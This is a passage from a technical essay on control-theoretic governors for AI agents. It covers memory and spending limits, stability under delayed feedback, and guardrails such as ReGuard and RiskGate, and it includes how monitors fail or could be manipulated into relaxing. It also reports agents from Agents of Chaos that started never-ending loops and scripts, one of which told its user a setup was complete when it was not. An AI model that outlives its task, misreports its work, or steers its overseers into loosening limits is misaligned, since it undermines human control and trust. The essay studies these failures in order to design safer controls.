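AgentCgroup instead limits each tool call. Its name comes from control groups, the Linux mechanism for limiting a set of processes. It works in three stages:

- Before a command runs, the agent may declare that it needs a lot of memory, as for a test suite, or a little, as for reading a file. The software gives the command its own control group with a matching limit.
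- When memory runs short, code inside the operating system's kernel delays low-priority commands that ask for more. If that isn't enough, it freezes them, which preserves their state.
- If the system still has to kill a command, or has throttled it beyond recovery, the software adds a plain-language explanation to the command's error output. This gives the peak memory use and suggests a smaller job, so the agent might run half the tests at a time.

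Zheng and colleagues tested the kernel controls by replaying three recordings of memory use at 50 times normal speed. Together they needed up to 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. Without AgentCgroup, the system killed one of the two low-priority processes, but with it all three finished and the high-priority one took only 2.8 percent longer. When 1,300 MB was available, AgentCgroup cut the high-priority process's 95th-percentile wait for memory by 29 percent, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

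The reported survival rates of 66 and 100 percent therefore mean that two of three processes survived in one case and all three in the other. The explanations to the agent, the most novel part of the design, also remain untested, because a recording can't respond to an error message by choosing a smaller job.

### Runaway activity

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately started a loop between two agents with chat accounts and command-line access. A researcher who owned neither agent told each one to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a protocol to coordinate their work, and one of them scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

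A spending cap would probably have missed this loop. It used fewer than 300 tokens an hour and, in total, fewer than the 64,000 that an example in Anthropic's documentation allots to one code review. The loop had no set end, such as a maximum number of turns or an expiry date. Nor did the two scripts that one of the agents started when a researcher asked it to monitor a file. They would run forever, but the agent reported that the setup was complete. In another test, ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each overwhelmed the owner's email server, which a limit on tokens would not have prevented.

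A fast loop can do far more damage than a slow one before anyone intervenes. On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost over 460 million dollars through a fault in its order router. The router was an ordinary program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and orders meant for the new code activated an obsolete function there. That function no longer received the count of shares already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each order.

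Knight had limits, but they could not stop the router from sending orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic control. The firm ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades were made, fell behind when volume was high, and relied on staff to know the limits and notice a breach. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

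US rules already required controls that act before a trade. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that reject orders in three situations:

- The order would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit in total.
- The price or size is outside set limits, for a single order or over a short period.
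- The order appears to be a duplicate.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks. In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight would pay 12 million dollars to settle the SEC's first case under the rule. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An engineer could apply the same check to an agent by limiting how many commands one request may generate.

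### Work cut off halfway

A budget can run out while an agent is changing something. Suppose the server agent has 60 calls left and starts moving customer records in 100 batches, using one call per batch. It will stop with the records split between two databases. Pausing the agent, as Anthropic's session budget does, preserves the agent's state but doesn't repair the databases.

The designer therefore has to include the remaining budget in the state when working out the safe set. If undoing a batch also takes one call, the agent must turn back after 30 batches, because after 31 it would have only 29 calls left to undo them. Not starting the move would be better than turning back. *Agent libOS* describes software that reserves the most a single call could use before sending it, and refuses a call that doesn't fit the remaining budget. The designer could reserve enough for the whole move in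 the same way, or keep a separate allowance that the agent may use only for cleaning up.

### Retries

An agent that keeps retrying a failed step can use up its budget without making progress, whether the step fails because of a fault or because a filter keeps blocking it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 reports from 21 software projects about agents that exceeded their budgets or had no budget control. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports. The largest single loss was about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the collection shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

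Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If the agent tries a deployment three times, the deployment program tries each request three times, and the cloud provider's library does the same, a single failing request can reach the provider 27 times. A separate limit on consecutive failures would stop these retries long before the main budget ran out, but it should allow for ordinary work, such as rerunning a failing test after each change.

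### Several agents, one total

Ten agents that each stay within a 50-dollar limit can spend 500 dollars together. In Docker, all agents that refer to the same named budget draw on one total, so an agent cannot multiply its allowance by delegating work. *Agent libOS* charges resource use to the process responsible and to every process above it in the chain of delegation.

A shared total still fails if two agents check it at the same moment. With 10 dollars left, both may see that an 8-dollar job fits, and together they spend 16. Khan reproduced this fault with a shared counter, and all 30 runs exceeded the limit. None of 30 runs exceeded the limit when a lock let only one agent at a time check and update the counter.

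Reserving money before each call also prevents the fault, but ties up part of the budget. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what calls cost. With $10 left and calls costing 50 cents each, only three to five could run at once. More accurate estimates reduced the excess but could add a second or more to each call. Khan also warns that some reasoning models produce hidden tokens that the usual limit on output doesn't cover, so the reservation may be too small.

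The total must also cover everything the company wants to limit. Docker's cost limit leaves out models with no listed price, and its counters reset to zero when the software restarts. Anthropic's budget covers a single session, so a faulty program that opens a new session every minute could run up an enormous bill without exceeding any session's cap. Avilla therefore recommends using the session budget alongside organisation-wide spending limits.

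## Setting gain and delay, and running several governors together

A spending governor with the right set point can still make an agent's spending swing out of control if it makes large corrections based on old figures. The older the figures are, the smaller each correction has to be. For a simple loop, an exact formula gives the largest safe correction.

### How delay lowers the highest safe gain

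Suppose a governor holds the server agent's spending at a target rate by changing its hourly allowance, and the agent always spends the whole allowance. Let x(t) be the overspend in hour t. The cost report is d hours out of date, and each hour the governor cuts the allowance by k times the overspend in the report. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d)

The gain k is the fraction of the reported error that one correction removes. The mill engine with an integral governor had d = 0. When the governor closed the valve by 1 point for each rpm of error, it lowered the speed by twice the error, so k was 2. Any higher gain made the swings grow.

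For any delay, the overspend dies away if k is above 0 and below

2 sin(π/(4d + 2))

| Delay in steps (d) | Ceiling on the gain | Steps in one full swing at the ceiling | Highest gain without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 | 0.035 |

A governor that removes half the reported error each hour is therefore safe when its reports are two hours old, but if they are five hours old, it makes the spending swing more and more widely.

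The next table shows how the loop behaves with a delay of one hour, where the ceiling is 1. The agent has been overspending by 16 dollars an hour for some time when the company turns the governor on.

| Gain | Overspend in hours 0 to 8, in dollars per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16, 8, 0, −4, −4, −2, 0, 1, 1 | Swings shrink |
| 1 | 16, 0, −16, −16, 0, 16, 16, 0, −16 | Swings repeat forever |
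| 1.25 | 16, −4, −24, −19, 11, 35, 21, −22, −49 | Swings grow |

At a gain of 0.5, spending reaches its target in hour 2. The latest report still shows the 8-dollar overspend from hour 1, so the governor unnecessarily cuts another 4 dollars. The same thing happens at any gain above 0.25. The ceiling is the gain at which these mistaken corrections are just large enough to keep the swings going.

The formula comes from working out when that happens. At the ceiling, the error is a steady wave that advances by an angle θ at each step. The largest change between steps is 2 sin(θ/2) times the wave's height, and the largest correction is k times the height, so k = 2 sin(θ/2). The correction must also be timed to produce that change, which requires (d + ½)θ = 90°. With a delay of one step, θ is 60°, so a full cycle takes six steps and k = 2 sin 30° = 1.

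A gain just below the ceiling is a poor choice because the swings die away slowly. For delays of one step or more, the highest gain without overshoot is about a quarter of the ceiling. It is a sensible starting point because the loop stays stable even if the agent responds almost four times as strongly as the engineer estimated, or if the delay is four times as long. However, it corrects errors slowly. With a delay of ten steps, it shrinks the error by at most 9 percent per step. Getting fresher data is therefore better than lowering the gain, and halving the delay from ten steps to five nearly doubles both figures in the table.

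### Delayed checking among language models

The same problem could arise when one language model checks the work of others, because the checker takes time to read a claim and look for evidence. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, June 2026, revised September) derives the ceiling for a mathematical model of this situation.

In the model, each agent's belief about a claim is a number. At every step, the agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, and a verifier pushes each agent back towards the truth in proportion to the agent's error some steps earlier. Faulty agents pull constantly in the wrong direction, and a few agents with reliable evidence stay at the truth. The equations separate into independent loops:

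x(t+1) = a x(t) − k x(t−d)

The number a measures how much of an error survives one step of discussion without the verifier. When a is close to 1, discussion barely reduces the error and the ceiling is the one in the table. With a delay of two steps, the ceiling rises from 0.618 to 0.78 if a is 0.5, and to 1 if a is 0.

If the agents' messages to each other are as late as the verifier's corrections, the gains from discussion and from the verifier add up, and their sum must stay below the ceiling in the table. With a delay of two steps and a discussion gain of 0.4, the verifier's gain must stay below 0.218. However, the faulty agents' pull leaves a lasting error, as in the mill engine with a proportional governor, and this error is larger when the verifier is weaker.

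Itkin also simulated a verifier whose corrections level off for large errors. At delays of one, two and three steps, sustained oscillation began at 1.017 times the predicted ceiling, the first value tested above it.

The experiments with real language models give weaker support. In one, groups of agents estimated eight quantities with known values. A program that had the right answers calculated a correction and suggested a new estimate to each agent. The prompt told the agents to follow these suggestions and the other agents' estimates, without using outside knowledge. The gain was 0.5, which is stable with no lag but well above the ceiling at a lag of five steps. In five of six models, the error varied more at the five-step lag than with no lag, and in Qwen3.6-35B it varied 4.8 times as much. In those five models, the estimates swung to both sides of the true value in at least 96 percent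 of runs at the five-step lag and at most 4 percent with no lag. The difference for the sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, was not statistically significant.

This shows that language models relay a delayed correction and produce the expected swings. But the program imposed the correction rule, so the experiment could not show whether ordinary fact-checking follows it.

A larger study in September 2026 tested ordinary fact-checking but did not settle the question. Three agents answered 400 factual questions alongside four fixed agents that gave wrong answers. A verifier commented on either their latest answers or their answers from five steps earlier. The agents often declined to answer, which left gaps that cannot be scored as true or false. Depending on how one fills those gaps, the longer lag could have made the answers either more or less variable. The share of all responses, including non-answers,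 that Itkin classified as wrong fluctuated about equally at both lags, within the uncertainty. The clearest difference was that, on one of the two sets of questions, agents declined to answer 11.6 percent of the time at the longer lag and 12.8 percent at the shorter one.

An engineer should therefore use the ceiling as a warning and measure the actual loop. The length of the swings can help identify their cause. If the spending figures rise and fall every 22 hours, for example, a likely cause is a five-hour delay in the reports.

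The loop's stability also depends on how the agents react to the governor. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 240 agents that could gain by breaking a rule, and an institution that used out-of-date figures to punish them. When agents broke the rule as soon as punishment looked unlikely, the system was stable with no delay, but 96 percent of runs went into large swings once the delay reached eight steps. Runs with fixed-policy agents never had these swings. With agents that learned from past punishments, 66 percent of runs had them at a delay of 20 steps, although many runs were unstable even without a delay. In a simplified continuous-time version of this system, the gain times the delay has to stay below π/2, or about 1.57, for the loop to be stable. The discrete-time formula gives nearly the same limit when the delay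 is long.

### The Uber crash

Delay can be harmful even in a loop that never oscillates. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records what the car's software calculated in the last seconds before the crash.

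| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
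| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new object and could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When she was partly in the lane, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

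Uber called the next step "action suppression". Whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software held back the braking for one second. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

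The car was already slowing gently for a planned turn. During the pause, its speed fell from 43.2 to 40.5 miles per hour, and it travelled about 19 metres. After the pause, a further restriction allowed the software to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded its first warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

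Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the crash. At the permitted rate of increase, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the software's maximum, but only 1.2 seconds were left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39. The longer delay was the 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and predicting that she would be in the car's path.

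The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. They also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

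The pause still illustrates a common tuning mistake. Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms but adds delay, so the governor has to start earlier to compensate. A car at 43 miles per hour travels about 19 metres during a one-second check, so its sensors must detect hazards that much farther away. If they cannot, the governor can brake gently while it checks.

After the crash, Uber removed the pause in stages, raised the limit on the rate of increase in braking to 20 metres per second cubed, and let the car brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe. It also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 miles per hour instead of 45.

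### A governor that causes the failures it responds to

Some governors disturb the agent each time they act. For example, lowering an agent's memory limit might kill a command that was working properly. If the governor responds to that failure by tightening control further, it can make the problem worse.

In *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, Veronique Ziegler (2026) deliberately created this situation. An agent had to find and summarise a file, but the prompt gave the wrong name or location for the file. The governor steered the agent towards inspecting the folders and blocked it from repeating failed actions. Its five levels of strictness ranged from 0 in normal operation to 0.99 once the agent had found the file, with 0.75 used after a failed tool call.

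Each time the governor became stricter, the experiment made the agent's next tool call fail with a probability of α times the square of the increase in strictness, capped at 1. Going from 0 to 0.75 therefore caused a failure 56 percent of the time with α at 1, and every time with α at 2. The governor recorded the failure against the action the agent had been attempting. If that was the right action, the governor could then block every further attempt, even though the fault had lasted only one call. Ziegler calls a long run of such blocks a block storm.

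The remedy was a backoff rule, which made the governor step aside more often after it had caused failures. The rule kept a running average of those failures:

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 if the governor caused a failure, or + 0 if it did not

The governor then acted with probability 1 − (backoff strength × average). After one failure the average is 0.3, so at a strength of 3 the governor acts 10 percent of the time. After one more tool call without such a failure, it acts 37 percent of the time.

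The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the 576 episodes covered six tasks. Each success rate in the table comes from 48 episodes.

| Setting | No backoff | Strength 1.5 | Strength 3 | Strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with α at 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Success with α at 1 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Success with α at 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Blocks per episode with α at 2 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

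Without backoff, the success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.33 as the cost of tightening rose. An intermediate backoff restored it to 0.75. Strengths 3 and 6 differed by only two episodes out of 48, so the best setting is unclear. Most of the recovery came from three tasks, where successes rose from 1 in 24 episodes to 23 in 24. On another task, they fell from 8 in 8 to 5 in 8.

Ziegler ran a simple scripted agent without a governor, but did not run Gemini that way. An agent that tended to repeat failed actions succeeded 31 percent of the time with no governor and 88 percent with a governor that caused no failures. With α at 2, the governor reduced the success rate to 19 percent, lower than with no governor. Backoff raised it to 40 percent. When the governor instead backed off at random, about as often, the success rate was only 30 percent, which suggests that the timing of the backoff mattered.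 Backoff did not help a more impulsive agent, which rarely succeeded without a governor.

These figures do not show how often real governors cause failures, because the experiment imposed those failures. It also identified for the backoff rule exactly which failures the governor had caused. A real governor would have to distinguish these from ordinary faults, and if it misclassified an ordinary fault, it would relax when the agent itself was at fault. Letting the agent retry a temporary failure a fixed number of times, or letting the record of a failure expire, may be simpler, and Ziegler suggests comparing backoff with both.

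### Several governors on one agent

Governors that are each well tuned can be unstable together. Suppose the finance and engineering teams each build a governor that adjusts the server agent's allowance from the same cost report, which is two hours old. Each has a gain of 0.4, below the ceiling of 0.618. When both run, their gains add up to 0.8, which exceeds the ceiling, so the swings in spending grow. Neither team would find the fault by testing only its own governor.

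One solution is to run the governors at very different speeds. *Standard control elements*, a set of lecture slides on process control, recommends that each controller in a chain be about ten times slower than the one it directs, and at least four times. Its example is a distillation column with three nested controllers, whose response times are 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds.

The gap is needed because the slower controller should respond only to the settled result of the faster one. Suppose a throttle removes half of the remaining difference between an agent's pace and its allowance every minute, and a second governor sets the allowance. If the second governor acts every minute, half of its last change has yet to take effect, and it may correct the same error twice. After four minutes only 6 percent of the change remains, and after ten minutes only 0.1 percent. An agent might therefore have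 a filter that checks every call, a throttle that adjusts each minute, and a budget governor that adjusts every ten minutes or more. The KL controllers described earlier similarly use a low gain for a quantity that changes slowly.

A governor that relies on a language model belongs among the slow ones. When the model adjusts the settings of a faster controller, *Large Language Models in the Loop* counts the model's response time as part of the delay. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps its last settings.

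The designer also has to decide which governor yields when two disagree. Uber avoided this decision in its test cars. The Volvo that hit the woman in Tempe had its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB, the two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way of ranking two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for when each system has priority.

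When several governors limit the same thing, the simplest rule is to obey the strictest. If the memory governor allows 8 calls a minute, the spending governor 12 and the error governor 20, the agent may make 8. Engineers call the component that makes this choice a selector. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) lists selectors among the standard tools of industrial control.

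A selector that takes the lowest value is not enough when limits conflict. During an outage, one governor might require at least 10 restarts a minute while another allows at most 6. The designer can handle this with two selectors in a row, one that takes the higher value and one that takes the lower. The last selector determines which limit has priority, so if the limit of 6 protects a database from overload, the selector that takes the lower value should come last. Skogestad (2026) argues that simple elements like these can handle changing and conflicting limits, which academics had believed only a controller with a full mathematical model could do well.

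The same choice arises when a governor reaches its limit. *Standard Advanced control elements* recommends pairing a control that may reach its limit with a variable that the designer can give up controlling. A throttle that can slow the agent only to one call a minute may be a reasonable way to control the monthly bill, but preventing data loss requires a control that will still have some effect in an emergency.

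### Windup when another limit is active

Selectors add another cause of windup, the fault that made the cruise control in the first section overshoot after a steep hill. Only one governor's limit is in force at a time, and an integral governor whose limit is not in force keeps adding up errors it cannot correct.

Suppose each call costs one dollar and the spending governor's set point is 10 dollars a minute. Every minute, the governor raises the allowance by half of any underspend or lowers it by half of any overspend. Then a memory shortage holds the agent to 8 calls a minute for an hour. Each minute, the spending governor measures an underspend of 2 dollars and raises the allowance by 1 dollar. The increases have no effect while the shortage lasts, but after an hour the allowance has risen from 10 to 70 dollars a minute.

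When the shortage ends, the agent can suddenly make 70 calls a minute. The governor cuts the allowance to 40 dollars, then to 25, then to 17.50. Although the set point and gain are correct throughout, the agent overspends by about 120 dollars in total before the allowance returns to normal.

To prevent this, the governor should start each correction from the limit that was in force, not from its own last output. During the shortage, that limit is 8 dollars, so the spending governor adds 1 and outputs 9, and it repeats that output every minute until the shortage ends. When memory becomes available, the agent goes to 9 calls a minute, then 9.5, and approaches 10 without exceeding it.

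Every integral governor behind a selector needs this correction and must receive the selector's output as well as its own measurement. The same applies when a person overrides the governor or a filter blocks the agent's calls. Otherwise the governor accumulates error during the interruption and acts on it afterwards.

### When the agent can change its own control loop

So far, the agent's own way of working has stayed fixed while the governors acted. When an agent can change its settings, tools or goals, more parts of the loop can change. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (March 2026), Ali Eslami and Jiangbo Yu define agency as the authority to change such things while the system is running. They distinguish five levels, each of which includes the abilities of the levels below it.

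| Level | What the agent can change | Example for the server agent | What to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Follows a fixed restart procedure | Delay |
| 2 | Its memory and settings | Learns how long to wait before a restart | Speed of adaptation |
| 3 | Which tool or strategy it uses | Switches between restarting and adding servers | How often it switches |
| 4 | How its components fit together | Adds a diagnosis step before each repair | How often it reorganises |
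| 5 | Its goals and the design of its controllers | Decides to pursue lower cost instead of speed | Speed and range of redesign |

A system that is stable at each setting can become unstable if it changes settings too often. Suppose an agent has two strategies that both work, but switching between them causes a temporary disturbance. If the agent always picks whichever strategy currently looks better, it may switch again before the last disturbance fades. Eslami and Yu show that the agent then needs a minimum average time between switches, and that this time gets longer when the agent is also adapting or when its information arrives late.

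They express this as a budget. Let γ be the rate at which disturbances die away when nothing about the agent changes. Their proof guarantees stability if

γ > cost of adaptation + cost of redesign + cost of delay + cost of switching + cost of reorganising

Each of the first three penalties is a rate or a delay multiplied by the system's sensitivity to it. The penalty for switching is ln ν divided by the average time between switches, where ν is the largest factor by which one switch can multiply a measure of the disturbance. The penalty for reorganising has the same form.

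In the simulation of a small system with two controllers, γ was 0.609 and ν was 2.2. With slow adaptation, a delay of 0.03 seconds and 4 seconds between switches, the penalties were 0.120 for adaptation, 0.075 for delay and 0.197 for switching. They totaled 0.392, and the system settled. With much faster adaptation, a delay of 0.2 seconds and only 0.4 seconds between switches, the penalties totaled 5.27 and the system diverged.

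The same numbers show how the limits depend on each other. With slow adaptation and the short delay, the proof requires at least 1.9 seconds between switches. If the delay rises to 0.1 seconds, it requires at least 3.3 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, adaptation and delay use up the whole budget, so no interval between switches satisfies the condition. A system that fails the condition may still be stable, but the designer no longer has a proof that it is.

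Hysteresis can enforce the minimum time between switches. Suppose a governor puts the agent into a restricted mode when a risk score reaches 80 and releases it when the score falls to 50. If the score can change by at most 5 points a step, at least six steps must pass between switches. A designer who needs twelve steps can lower the release threshold to 20 or limit the score's change to 2.5 points a step. Lowering the threshold is usually safer, because limiting the score's change delays the response to a real danger.

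Nobody can yet calculate this budget for a language-model agent. The proof needs numbers for how quickly disturbances die away and how sensitive the system is to each kind of change, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that these may be hard to establish for language models. The simulation used two simple controllers with known equations.

The budget is still useful for deciding what to check when an agent gains authority. If the server company lets its agent choose between strategies, it will probably need slower adaptation, fresher data or less frequent switching elsewhere. Different teams often control these. One may retrain the model, another may add a tool that takes ten seconds to respond, and a third may shorten the interval between budget adjustments. Each change can look harmless to the team making it, so somebody has to be responsible for the total and approve changes to any part of it.

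## Keeping a graded limit from becoming an on/off switch

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes two ways of limiting a dangerous AI that resemble a governor and a switch. Stunting reduces what the system can do, such as by running it on slow hardware or restricting its data. A tripwire shuts the system down when a test detects forbidden behaviour, an unexpected ability or a suspicious change in its internal processing. According to John Danaher's summary of the book, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, too much stunting leaves just another piece of "dumb" software, while too little leaves a system that can overcome its handicap. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, adds that both methods seem only to stall a superintelligence, though a limited AI might still do enough useful work to help people reach a safer position.

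A governor is a kind of stunting that changes while the agent works, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right amount in advance. But it can become a tripwire without anyone intending it if it has no fallback action, if its limits can only tighten, if false alarms lead operators to loosen it, or if its limits conflict.

### When refusal is the only response

A filter with no fallback action can only refuse, and refusing is sometimes dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) gives the example of a robot that freezes mid-task. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) consider an agent steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to steer can cause a crash.

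They built a guardrail called ReGuard that learns both when to intervene and what to do instead. The designer supplies a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the system will reach from then on if it does everything it can to avoid failure:

safety value = max over ways of acting (min over future times of the margin)

Suppose a driver has three routes past an obstacle. The first hits it, the second passes within half a metre and the third within two metres. The safety value is 2, because the best route never comes closer than two metres. If every route hit the obstacle, the value would be negative even while the car was some distance away. The safe set therefore consists of the states with a value of zero or more.

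ReGuard estimates the same quantity for each proposed action, assuming the system acts optimally afterwards. If the estimate is positive, it passes the action. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from its recovery policy. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, both to make the estimates and to choose the recovery actions. The model read a text description of the scene and learned from simulated outcomes such as collisions.

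In the driving test, a car moved at a constant speed along a track with two obstacles, and the model repeatedly chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. Each model in the table steered at every step, so these figures measure only the recovery policy.

| What steered the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, which sees only text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
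| Same small model, trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within 8 percentage points of a filter with perfect information, while a much larger general model did far worse. ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its steering. The monitor flagged only 56 percent of the actions from which the recovery policy would fail, so it overestimated the policy's ability to recover.

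Pandya and colleagues then let three other language models drive, with each guardrail intervening only when its monitor predicted failure. They compared ReGuard with a version of LlamaGuard, a text-classification filter, that they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had no recovery policy, so it ended the run when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, because a run that ends early can't end in a crash, but its success rate was no higher than with no guardrail, because the stopped cars never reached the goal. Its way of stopping was also unrealistic, since ending a simulation is easier than stopping a moving car. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

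Pandya and colleagues paired LlamaGuard with a fallback recovery policy, which reached the goal 81.9 percent of the time when it controlled the agent throughout, but the pairing hardly improved LlamaGuard's success rate. LlamaGuard checked only one step ahead, so by the time it detected danger, the recovery policy often could no longer avoid it. The designer therefore has to set the trigger according to what the fallback can still achieve, as in the Simplex architecture.

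A guardrail can also need a fallback in tasks without physical motion. In a simulated shop, the agent had to bring a shopping cart below a 50-dollar budget by removing at most five items before checkout. If it removed cheap items first, it could run out of removals while still over budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the same small model without ReGuard's training succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, so special training is not always necessary.

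A good recovery policy can still intervene too often. In another driving test, ReGuard advised a language model that simulated a human driver. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, but ReGuard intervened on 62.1 percent of steps. A rate that high suggests the driver needs replacing or retraining.

The main obstacle to using ReGuard more widely is that it needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an action led to harm. Pandya and colleagues call this an open challenge for many kinds of agent. A company could simulate a shopping cart fairly easily, but simulating everything a command might do to its live servers would be much harder.

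### Limits that only tighten

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a governor called RiskGate. Its controller may tighten a limit, leave it alone or stop the agent, but it may never loosen a limit. One of its measured variables is the KL divergence between the agent's recent tool calls and its normal pattern. The controller calculates the remaining margin as

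margin = (threshold − divergence) / threshold

Marín and Chaudhary's main reason for the rule is that an attacker might induce the controller to relax. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the divergence is 0.08, which leaves a margin of 20 percent. If the attacker gets the threshold raised to 0.2, the margin rises to 60 percent although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. They also argue that wrongly allowing an action is worse than wrongly blocking one, because a person can review a blocked action and allow it later, but nobody can undo a data leak. This is often true, but blocking an action can also do permanent damage, as when a filter blocks the last backup before a disk fails.

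The formula also creates the opposite problem, because tightening the threshold makes the agent look worse. If the divergence stays at 0.08, three successive 10 percent cuts reduce the threshold to 0.073 and the margin from 20 percent to −10 percent. The same behaviour now breaks the limit, which calls for another cut, and the controller stops the agent once the threshold reaches its floor. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that RiskGate's forecast of when the agent will break its limits doesn't separate real drift from the effect of the controller's tightening. They accept this because the error is on the cautious side. They also expect tighter limits to push the agent back towards its normal pattern, but have not tested this.

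The RiskGate paper does not measure the design's performance. It works through two imagined cases with assumed numbers and compares the design with the eleven failures that Shapira and colleagues documented in *Agents of Chaos*. By the paper's assessment, RiskGate would cover two of these well, eight partly and one poorly. Without a false alarm rate from real use, nobody can say how quickly the limits would tighten on a harmless agent.

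A simple calculation shows how much the rate matters. Suppose each alarm cuts the server agent's hourly allowance of commands by 10 percent, and one action in every 50 sets off a false alarm. After 1,000 actions, 20 false alarms will have cut the allowance to 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, of its original size. The designer could instead raise the allowance slightly after each clean action, up to the original level. The table assumes that 49 clean actions follow each alarm.

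| Increase after each clean action | Allowance left after 1,000 actions | After 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | Almost nothing |
| 0.2% | 86% | 22% |
| 0.22% | 100% | 100% |

At a recovery rate of 0.2 percent, the agent needs 53 clean actions to make up for one alarm but gets only 49, so the allowance still shrinks, while at 0.22 percent the allowance recovers fully after each alarm. A designer who checked only the first 1,000 actions could easily miss the difference. The designer can use the same calculation to set a recovery rate high enough to offset the false alarms expected from a harmless agent.

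An attacker could also use harmless commands to restore the allowance from 12 percent of its original size to full size, which would take about 1,050 commands at 0.2 percent per action. The governor should therefore never raise a limit above the value a person approved, and after a confirmed attack it should not raise the limit at all until a person approves. These precautions make Marín and Chaudhary's objection much weaker, because an attacker can regain at most the freedom the agent started with.

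RiskGate itself has two slower ways to relax a limit. An operator can loosen it, and a separate program uses the confirmed results of past decisions to learn which thresholds work best. Those results may take hours or months to arrive, so an agent that loses most of its allowance in one afternoon will usually have to wait for the operator.

### False alarms and impatient operators

When danger is rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 99 percent of dangerous actions but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. RiskGate's drift alarm aims for the same 1 percent false-alarm rate by default. In a million actions, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

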